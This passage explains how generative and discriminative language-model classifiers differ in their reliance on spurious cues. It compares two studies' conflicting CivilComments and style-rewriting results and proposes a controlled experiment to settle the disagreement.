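score for label y = log P(y) + Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens, y)

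The review "Complete waste of two hours of my time!" contains cues for both labels. If exclamation marks are 19 times as common in positive reviews, as in the earlier example, the exclamation mark adds log 19 ≈ 2.9 in favour of "positive". If "waste" is 30 times as common in negative reviews, it adds log 30 ≈ 3.4 in favour of "negative" and outweighs the exclamation mark.

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, argue that training a model to predict every token protects it from shortcuts. Once a discriminative classifier can label most texts correctly from a spurious cue, its loss on them is close to zero, so they provide little signal for learning anything else. A generative classifier still has to predict the remaining words. On CivilComments, the gradients from the largest group soon vanished in the discriminative model but not in the generative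 one. The generative classifier's worst-group accuracy was 61.4%, compared with 53.3% for ordinary discriminative training, although its average accuracy was much lower (79.8% against 90.6%).

Kasa, Raavi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in the Amazon study *Generative vs Discriminative?* (2026). They had a language model rewrite film-review sentences in Gen Z slang or Shakespearean English and made the style predict the sentiment. When style and sentiment agreed in 90% of the training sentences, worst-group accuracy was about 27% for BERT and near zero for a generative GPT-2. They also report overall accuracy of about 90%, which can't come from the test set they describe. Styles in that set are random, so each combination of style and sentiment would make up about a quarter of the sentences, and a model that failed on one of these groups could score at most about 75%.

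Both teams also tested CivilComments with the label either before or after the text. Putting the label first makes the classifier generative. When the label comes last, the model still learns to predict the words, but it chooses a label after one pass through the text. The table compares the models closest in size.

| Study | Position of the label | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
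| Li and colleagues | After the text | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Before the text (generative) | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Kasa and colleagues | After the text | 91.6% | 52.9% |
| Kasa and colleagues | Before the text (generative) | 89.7% | 27.1% |

The two studies disagree about which position is better, despite using the same dataset and similar models. One possible reason is that their classifiers differ in how readily they predict "toxic". About 89% of the comments are not toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have been more accurate on average than Li and colleagues' generative classifier. That classifier probably flagged many more comments as toxic, which would raise its accuracy on the toxic groups without any change in the cues it used. Li and colleagues also chose their final models using an accuracy that counts both classes equally, while Kasa and colleagues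 used a score dominated by the larger class.

The same problem affects one of the Amazon study's main results. Its smallest generative model had an average accuracy of 88.6% and a worst-group accuracy of zero, which the paper describes as complete failure on the hardest group. A small model of a different type had the same accuracies, and both models had a weighted F1 of 0.833. A model that labelled every comment non-toxic would get all three scores. These two models had probably learned almost nothing about toxicity, so their results are not evidence of a shortcut.

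The teams' experiments on artificial data also differ. Li and colleagues compared logistic regression, a discriminative method, with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that assumes each class follows a bell curve. The generative method ignored the spurious cue when the intended feature was very consistent, but did worse than logistic regression when that feature varied more. Kasa and colleagues object that the generative method had an unfair advantage because its assumption matches how the data were made. They compared two small neural networks, one generative and one discriminative, with 17,410 and 18,440 parameters and the same training. The generative network did worse, and adding irrelevant features lowered its accuracy almost to chance. In Li and colleagues' experiments, irrelevant features mainly hurt logistic regression. A generative network that has to learn the shape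 of the data may waste much of its capacity on irrelevant detail.

The kind of cue could also matter. An exclamation mark affects one term in the generative score, but Shakespearean English affects nearly all of them and can outweigh a few words of opinion. If that explains the film-review result, generative classifiers should do better than discriminative ones when the cue is a single token and worse when it is a style present throughout the text.

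To decide between the two studies, researchers could train two classifiers with the same architecture and texts, one with the label before each text and the other with the label after it. They should choose the final models by the same rule and repeat each run with several random seeds. They should then set the thresholds so that both classifiers flag the same share of comments, and compare worst-group accuracy. To check that any remaining difference comes from reliance on the cue, they should also vary how much of the text the cue occupies and edit only the cue.
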